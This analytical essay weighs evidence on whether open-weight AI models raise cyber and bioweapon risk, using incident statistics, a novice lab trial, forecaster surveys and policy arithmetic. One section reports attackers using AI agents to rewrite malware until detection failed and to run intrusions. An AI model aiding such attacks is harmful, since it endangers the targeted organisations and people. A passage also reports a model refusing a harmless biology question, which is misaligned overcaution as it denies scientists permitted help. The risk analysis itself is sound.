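The usual reference points are two attacks from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry locked computers in 150 countries and demanded $300 in bitcoin to unlock each one. Eling recounts in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* that it crippled hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. Johansmeyer puts the cost of WannaCry at $5.2 billion and that of NotPetya, which struck the following month, at $13 billion. Every later attack on the list cost less than $2 billion.

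These figures are rough. Many come from magazine articles about the worst viruses in history, and published estimates for NotPetya alone run from $3 billion to $57 billion. Johansmeyer stresses that catastrophes have become rarer and cheaper since 2007, but part of that fall may come from the estimates, because the figures for several of the costliest early attacks came from mi2g, a firm that critics accused of spreading fear. In an earlier article for The Loop, *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, Johansmeyer emphasised the opposite trend. Three of the attacks on the list came in 2023 and 2024, compared with four in the previous 15 years. But all three came before DeepSeek released R1, so capable open-weight models can't have caused that cluster.

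The list has no entry for 2025. At the recent rate of 0.41 attacks a year, the probability of a quiet year is 66%, and it would still be 44% if AI had doubled the rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.5. A second quiet year would raise it to 2.3, which would lower a 50% belief in the doubling to about 30%. Two quiet years would be much stronger evidence than two years without an epidemic, but reaching a ratio of 10 would still take between five and six quiet years, or about 20 for attacks that cost at least $10 billion.

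### Which counts have risen

Published counts of ordinary attacks rose in America and Britain but fell in New Zealand, where the country's cyber agency, the NCSC, recorded fewer incidents in its *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* than in its *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*. The table also includes FBI figures, as reported by SC Media, for ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The figures for Britain's worst incidents come from CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week*.

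| Count | Earlier period | Later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet crime complaints to the FBI | 859,532 (2024) | 1,008,597 (2025) | +17% |
| Losses in those complaints | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| Ransomware complaints to the FBI | 3,156 (2024) | 3,611 (2025) | +14% |
| Britain, "nationally significant" incidents | 89 (year to August 2024) | 204 (year to August 2025) | +129% |
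| Britain, "highly significant" incidents | about 12 | 18 | nearly +50% |
| New Zealand, all incidents | 1,249 (July to September 2025) | 1,131 (October to December 2025) | −9% |
| New Zealand, direct losses | NZ$12.4 million | NZ$3.2 million | about −75% |

Chance can't explain the American rise, but AI may not explain much of it either. Losses had been growing quickly for years. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives $4.2 billion for 2020 and $6.9 billion for 2021, a jump of 64%. Losses grew by 33% in 2024, so the 26% growth in 2025 does not stand out. The FBI linked $893 million of the 2025 losses to AI. Even if none of those losses would have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the increase. That share could be too low, because victims don't always notice when a criminal has used AI. Most of the money was lost to fraud, so the total is a better measure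 of scams than of hacking.

The British rise in nationally significant incidents is the most striking, and it is far too large to be chance. The rise from about 12 to 18 in the more serious category is weaker evidence. If the underlying rate had not changed, the two years would differ by at least that much roughly a third of the time. That category had also been growing for three years, so its growth began before R1.

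The fall in New Zealand's figures doesn't show that AI has had no effect, because they vary so much from quarter to quarter. Losses fell by three-quarters after more than doubling in the previous three months. Moderately serious incidents rose from 27 to 41 even as the total fell.

Methods of attack have changed more clearly. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of data breaches in its latest study began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw. For the first time in the study's 19 years, this was more common than using stolen passwords and other credentials. We would expect such a shift if AI helped attackers find and exploit flaws, but the shift doesn't mean there were more attacks overall. National Law Review's *Verizon’s 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Highlights* (2026) describes the attacks in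 the same study as consistent with earlier years, apart from new methods.

All these counts stop in 2025 or earlier, so they can't show the effect of DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3. The University of Maryland's *Cyber Events Database* continues to July 2026, but its researchers searched world news more widely for events from January 2025 onward, the month R1 was released. Any increase in recorded hacking after R1 could therefore be due to the wider search rather than the model.

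One finding connects a rise in attacks to open-weight models. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, which says that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malicious software. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model, but says DeepSeek's are popular because they perform well and users can customise them. This is some evidence of a real effect, but it would be stronger with a comparison group, because the groups that adopted AI may have been expanding anyway.

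### What attackers did with closed and open models

Detailed cases show more about what AI contributes. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude at every stage, mostly against government, military and diplomatic targets in Ukraine and Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

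Anthropic also investigated criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another intrusion went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The criminals also stole victims' access keys to AI services, and used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack others.

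Both operations used Claude, a closed model. They show that attackers can do a lot with a closed model even when its developer is looking for them, but they are not evidence that open weights cause harm. Like Anthropic's biology cases, they also don't show how common such activity is.

Attackers have used open-weight models too. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found an espionage campaign that relied on both DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had come out only that April, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The attackers had broken into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). Within nine days of Z.ai releasing GLM-5.2, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with attacks, according to a security consultant cited in Axios'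 *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

The open-weight model sometimes contributed little. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker who let a DeepSeek model choose targets, find published attack code and try it without supervision. Every such attack that Unit 42 recovered failed, but the hacker manually took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 could study the operation because the AI agent accidentally put the hacker's files on the open internet, so researchers may know most about the least careful attackers.

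This hacker used DeepSeek's own online service rather than a private copy of the weights, so DeepSeek could in principle have seen and blocked the requests. The accounts of the Hunt.io and TeamT5 findings don't establish that attackers ran private copies either. These cases show that attackers use models whose weights are public, but some of the harm may come from a hosted service's weak safeguards, which a developer could strengthen.

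Attackers could probably do much of this work privately now. Lawfare describes a hacker who used the closed models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and argues that Qwen 3.6, which runs on a person's own machine, would now be enough for the same attack. Open models also help defenders. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company used an open model against an autonomous attack after the safeguards on American models got in the way. A steady number of successful attacks could therefore mean that attackers and defenders have both improved.

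### Do more small attacks mean more catastrophes?

Suppose one serious attack in 500 becomes a catastrophe. With 200 serious attacks a year, a catastrophe happens every two and a half years on average. If AI doubles the number of serious attacks and nothing else changes, the average wait halves to 15 months. On this view, the rise in ordinary attacks is an early measurement of the rise in catastrophes.

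This calculation works for any fixed distribution of losses, but it matters most when the distribution has a heavy tail, as it does for wars and terrorism. Cyber losses look heavy-tailed too. In New Zealand, 56 incidents accounted for 97% of reported losses in the third quarter of 2025. Two viruses, SoBig and MyDoom, account for about 41% of the losses on Johansmeyer's list.

Connected systems could make the tail heavier still, because an attack on one can spread to others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that analysts who ignore such links or assume a light tail can underestimate extreme losses. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has imagined an attack on the world's financial system that costs $3.5 trillion over five years, almost 50 times the largest loss on Johansmeyer's list. Johansmeyer doubts such predictions because so little data supports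 them.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a fixed proportion of attacks are catastrophic. If AI mainly adds cheap attacks on minor targets, the total will rise much faster than the number of catastrophes. Anthropic thinks AI has lowered the cost of attacks while leaving the potential payoff largely unchanged, which encourages attackers to pursue more targets that were once barely worth the effort. It also says that humans directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions in its report.

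The statistics also give little support to a fixed proportion. If Britain's highly significant incidents had grown as fast as its nationally significant ones, there would have been about 27 instead of 18, though with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. The longer American record is stronger evidence. Losses reported to the FBI grew about sixteenfold between 2015 and 2024, but only two attacks on Johansmeyer's list from those years, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost over $2 billion. Better reporting explains some of the growth in ordinary losses, but ordinary cybercrime can evidently grow a great deal without a matching growth in catastrophes.

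One reason may be that the largest attacks need different motives from ordinary spying or crime. Spies want to stay hidden and criminals want victims who can pay, so neither gains much by shutting down a country's hospitals or banks, which would also bring a far stronger response from governments. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. If only a few governments have both a reason to cause such damage and the access to do it, making hacking easier for everyone else may hardly change the risk.

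History supports this only in part. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* attributes $40 billion of losses over 26 years to attacks by states, about a ninth of the total for the 24 events. People outside government therefore seem to have caused most of the damage. They can cause a catastrophe without intending to, because a self-copying program can spread much further than its author planned.

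Access can also spread. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and published in April 2017, and both attacks came within eleven weeks of its publication. Like a model's published weights, the tool was impossible to withdraw. More recently, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates claimed that their access to an energy company let them control the current in customers' home car chargers. If that is true, criminals can already reach systems where they could do physical damage, and their motives are the main thing holding them back.

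### Separating the number of attacks from the damage

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, offer a way to treat these possibilities separately. They model nine kinds of attack and estimate the expected yearly loss from each by multiplying four quantities:

1. the number of attackers;
2. the number of attempts each attacker makes per year;
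3. the probability that an attempt succeeds;
4. the damage from a successful attack.

In an invented example, 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $5 million in damage. That gives 20 successful attacks and an expected loss of $100 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts, successful attacks rise to 40 and the expected loss to $200 million. If AI instead doubles the damage per successful attack, the loss also doubles, but the count stays at 20. Incident counts can therefore be used to test for a change in the combined effect of the number of groups, attempts per group and success rate, but not for a change in damage per attack, on which a catastrophe largely depends.

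Murray and colleagues first estimate a baseline for each kind of attack, the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. They base it on intelligence about hacking groups, past cases and expert judgement, and a specialist checks the result. They then estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score on two hacking tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general method. The baseline is hard to measure because many organisations don't disclose breaches and attackers don't publish their failures. It also gets harder each year to find attackers who don't use AI.

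In seven of the nine models, the AI available in 2025 increased the expected loss. All four quantities contributed to the increase, including the damage per attack, so the models don't support the view that AI only adds more small attacks. But this is weak evidence about catastrophes. Nine specialists gave estimates for just one kind of attack, and the study used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

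### What hacking can say about biology

Hacking provides good evidence that some malicious people adopt open-weight models within weeks of release. The lack of biological attacks is therefore hard to explain by saying that malicious people ignore these models. Would-be biological attackers might still be slower to adopt them, since hackers already work with computers every day.

The cyber record is weaker evidence about whether a model can help someone make a weapon. The documented cases show that AI has been useful to hackers. If it hadn't been, a defender of open models could reasonably have doubted that it would help in a laboratory, where a model can do less of the work. The cases remove that argument, but they don't show that AI would help in a laboratory. An AI agent can try an attack, read the error message and try again within minutes, and nobody can repeat an experiment on growing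 cells that quickly, so a model could greatly increase hacking and still add almost nothing to biological attacks.

Another difference is that cheaper hacking gives people who want money a reason to do more of it, while cheaper biological weapons would attract only the very few people who already want to use them. So if cyber attacks doubled, that would be no reason to expect biological attacks to double.

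Failed attacks are as useful as successful ones for finding out what stops attackers. Batalis told Transformer that for cyber attacks "there's this huge sample size of both successful and failed" cases. In the operation Unit 42 studied, researchers could see that the AI agent's targets lacked the particular settings it needed. They could then test whether a newer model gets around that obstacle. In biology, researchers have to create their own sample by running laboratory trials with novices.

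## What evidence could count against the danger?

Defenders of open models can fairly complain that the low-base-rate argument makes warnings untestable, because if a quiet year never counts against a warning, it seems that nothing does.

A few quiet years can discredit a forecast of a surge to one mass-casualty attack a year, but not a forecast of the small rise in epidemic risk from the expert survey. Five quiet years favor the old rate over a forecast by a likelihood ratio of 10 only if the forecast adds at least 0.46 attacks a year to the old rate, or nearly one every two years. Five years is too short to test a smaller rise properly.

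The same lack of events makes high estimates harder to support. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1% can't cite a past epidemic of that size caused by terrorists, because there hasn't been one. High estimates therefore depend on chains of judgements, as in Righetti's model, or on imagined scenarios. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn policymakers about using fiction to predict the effects of AI. A scenario can help people think about how an attack might happen, but it doesn't show how likely the attack is.

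In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research then available and concluded that it did not support the popular fears, much as 1a3orn had earlier. They examined four studies in which people used chatbots to plan biological attacks. One reported a clear potential for uplift but had no comparison group using only the internet. The other three had such a group. Two of them found no significant benefit, and in the third Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without making clear whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues also found no research connecting better information to success in the later stages of an attack.

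Reassuring forecasts can be just as hard to test. CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and a few more quiet years would fit that forecast about as well as they would fit Righetti's.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test some of the steps that lead to an attack without waiting for one. The largest public experiment of this kind, from the nonprofit Active Site, is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without their safety classifiers.

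Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to complete five harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, and nobody taught them how. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core set. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

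Nine successes are too few to distinguish a small benefit from none, but they count against a large one. If we let the success rate without AI take whatever value best fits each hypothesis, the results on the core set favour "no effect" over a doubling by about 2.6 to 1, and over a fivefold increase by nearly 40 to 1. Someone who had thought no effect and a fivefold increase equally likely should now give the increase a probability of about 2.5%. The eight-week laboratory trial therefore produced a larger likelihood ratio than 190 quiet years would produce against the experts' higher epidemic estimate. But the trial tests a narrower claim, because it leaves out most of what an attacker must do.

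Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials provided, and did the tasks separately instead of as one project. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the tasks, but might have more than eight weeks and no ban on studying at home. The trial was also too small for its purpose. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

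### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Finding no uplift is more reassuring if novices failed because they lacked hands-on laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't supply, than if they failed because the chatbot gave them bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated why the novices failed for SecureBio and RAND by reading participants' conversations and notebooks.

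Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials and a method. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for the lab work itself could be as high as 41%. Those 29 may have been the more careful participants, though, and the others might have failed even with the right materials and method. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find more uplift.

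Newer models still have weaknesses. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. This is only mildly reassuring, because choosing the next step in new research is probably harder than helping somebody follow a known method. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks, which are closer to following a known method. Both benchmarks test the model alone, so neither can replace a trial with people.

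The trial tested older models, but its results are still a reasonable guide to the help a novice could get from many of this year's open-weight models, though perhaps not from the strongest, such as Kimi K3. If open-weight models lag by 6 to 12 months in biology, they matched the trial's models sometime between the end of 2025 and the summer of 2026. The trial's models also ran without safety classifiers, so participants probably got much the same help as they would have from an equally capable open-weight model.

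### How forecasters responded

Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out: 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them gave new estimates after learning the results. By Parry and colleagues' count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs, although the paper says that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

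This response to a surprising result is small but reasonable. The estimate includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with whether novices get help, and trained biologists may account for much of the rest.

Parry and colleagues then asked what the forecasters would believe if a repeat in 2026 found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group succeeding and 5% of the internet group. The median estimate rose to 0.7%, a little more than double. If half of the AI group succeeded, the median would be 1.3%. In Righetti's model, a fivefold uplift for people without a biology doctorate also roughly doubles the total risk, because they account for about a quarter of it before AI help and only their share is multiplied by five.

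These forecasters have therefore committed in advance to changing their minds, which answers the objection that their claim is untestable. But another failure to find uplift should lower their estimates only slightly, and by less than a positive result would raise them, because they expect only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A trial would count strongly against the danger only if it found no uplift where people who fear the models had predicted a lot. It would also need more participants, including some trained biologists.

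### Nine predictions about the first attack

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which contains nine falsifiable predictions. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out the likely causes.

In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (Pazzanese 2026, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*), Stephen Casper defines a major event as a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects the AI model used in such an event to be either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

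A prediction about how the first attack will happen can't be proven wrong until an attack happens, and it gives no estimate of how likely an attack is. Casper's prediction would be hard to refute even then, because only an attack with a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict it, and people would be tempted to call that model's safeguards poor afterward. Independent testers could make the prediction easier to test by rating each closed model's safeguards now.

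Other forecasts can be checked even if no attack happens. *AI and Biological Risk*, a forum post, gives dates by which AI should reach certain abilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers cybercrime, which happens often.

| Forecast | Source | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| In a 2026 repeat of the novice trial, 7% of the AI group complete the core tasks | Parry and colleagues | Repeat the trial |
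| By late 2025, AI can support novices in acquiring and using biological weapons | *AI and Biological Risk* | Test novices on harmless tasks with models from that time |
| Cybercrime losses by 2031 are about 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow | Forecasting Research Institute | Measure losses in 2031, though only one speed of progress will have happened |
| An open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one is behind the first major attack | Pazzanese | Wait for an attack |

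The pre-mortem examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments may contribute to an attack, and outsiders can also check today whether these groups are making those mistakes. If they are, an attack is easier to carry out, though it remains unknown whether anyone will attempt one.

### Deciding on weak evidence

Governments and developers have to decide about open releases before any of this evidence is strong. One way is to compare the expected loss that a restriction would prevent with what the restriction would cost. The expected loss prevented each year is

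q × Δ × s × L

where q is the probability that the danger is real, Δ is how much it adds to the yearly chance of a disaster, s is the share of that increase that the restriction removes, and L is the damage.

In an invented example, a policymaker thinks there is a 50% chance, q, that open models add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that does $1 trillion in damage. The policymaker expects a restriction to remove half of that increase, which would prevent 0.5 × 0.012 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $3 billion, of expected damage a year. Two quiet years lower q from 50% to 49.4%, which reduces that benefit by about $36 million a year. A sceptic who starts with q at 5% would estimate the benefit at $300 million a year. The quiet years therefore make almost no difference to the decision, but the initial disagreement about q changes the estimated benefit tenfold.

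The share s of the added danger that a restriction removes could matter as much. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and nobody can recall the ones already released, so an American restriction might remove far less than half. If it removed 5%, the benefit in the example would again be $300 million.

The harm from restricting open models is harder to estimate, and some of it would fall on legitimate scientists. *Asking open models about molecular biology* reports that the closed model Claude Opus 5.5 refused a harmless question about clinical samples on biosecurity grounds, while all the open models tested answered it. Researchers who could use only closed models would have fewer ways around such refusals. Breaking Defense warns that the heavy-handed rules that might follow a major attack, including limits on distributing models, could slow American AI to China's benefit.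 That gives AI companies a reason to take smaller precautions first.

People who favour caution often argue that a developer can't take back published weights, whereas a government can lift a mistaken restriction the next year. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose a tiered system, in which a developer may release a model more openly only after a rigorous risk assessment. On this view, weak evidence of danger is enough to justify a delay, because waiting preserves the choice of whether to release. The argument is weaker when a rival is about to release an equally capable model, since delay then does little to preserve that choice. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, adds that governments can estimate the loss even when little is known, and wants the US government to extend its insurance exercise on terrorist attacks to the most severe AI risks.

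Opponents of restriction reply that a large enough imagined loss can justify almost anything if nobody has to show that its probability is more than a guess. Peppin and colleagues wanted policy to prioritize better accounts of how a model leads to physical harm, and experiments to test them, over mandating assessments of doubtful validity. They were writing about the models of 2024 and did not rule out danger from later ones. Casper, one of those colleagues, later co-wrote the pre-mortem.

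Lawson (2026) argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* that speculative threats also draw attention away from familiar ones. In Lawson's view, warnings of technological doom in the late 1990s helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism. Most known plots involving AI were conventional, which gives the argument some support. It is stronger against making biological attacks the main concern than against cheap precautions such as screening DNA orders.

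A delay is more useful if someone uses it to gather evidence. Active Site's trial lasted eight weeks, shorter than all the estimates of the open-weight lag. But the results did not appear until February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and by then some open models may already have caught up with the closed ones in the trial.
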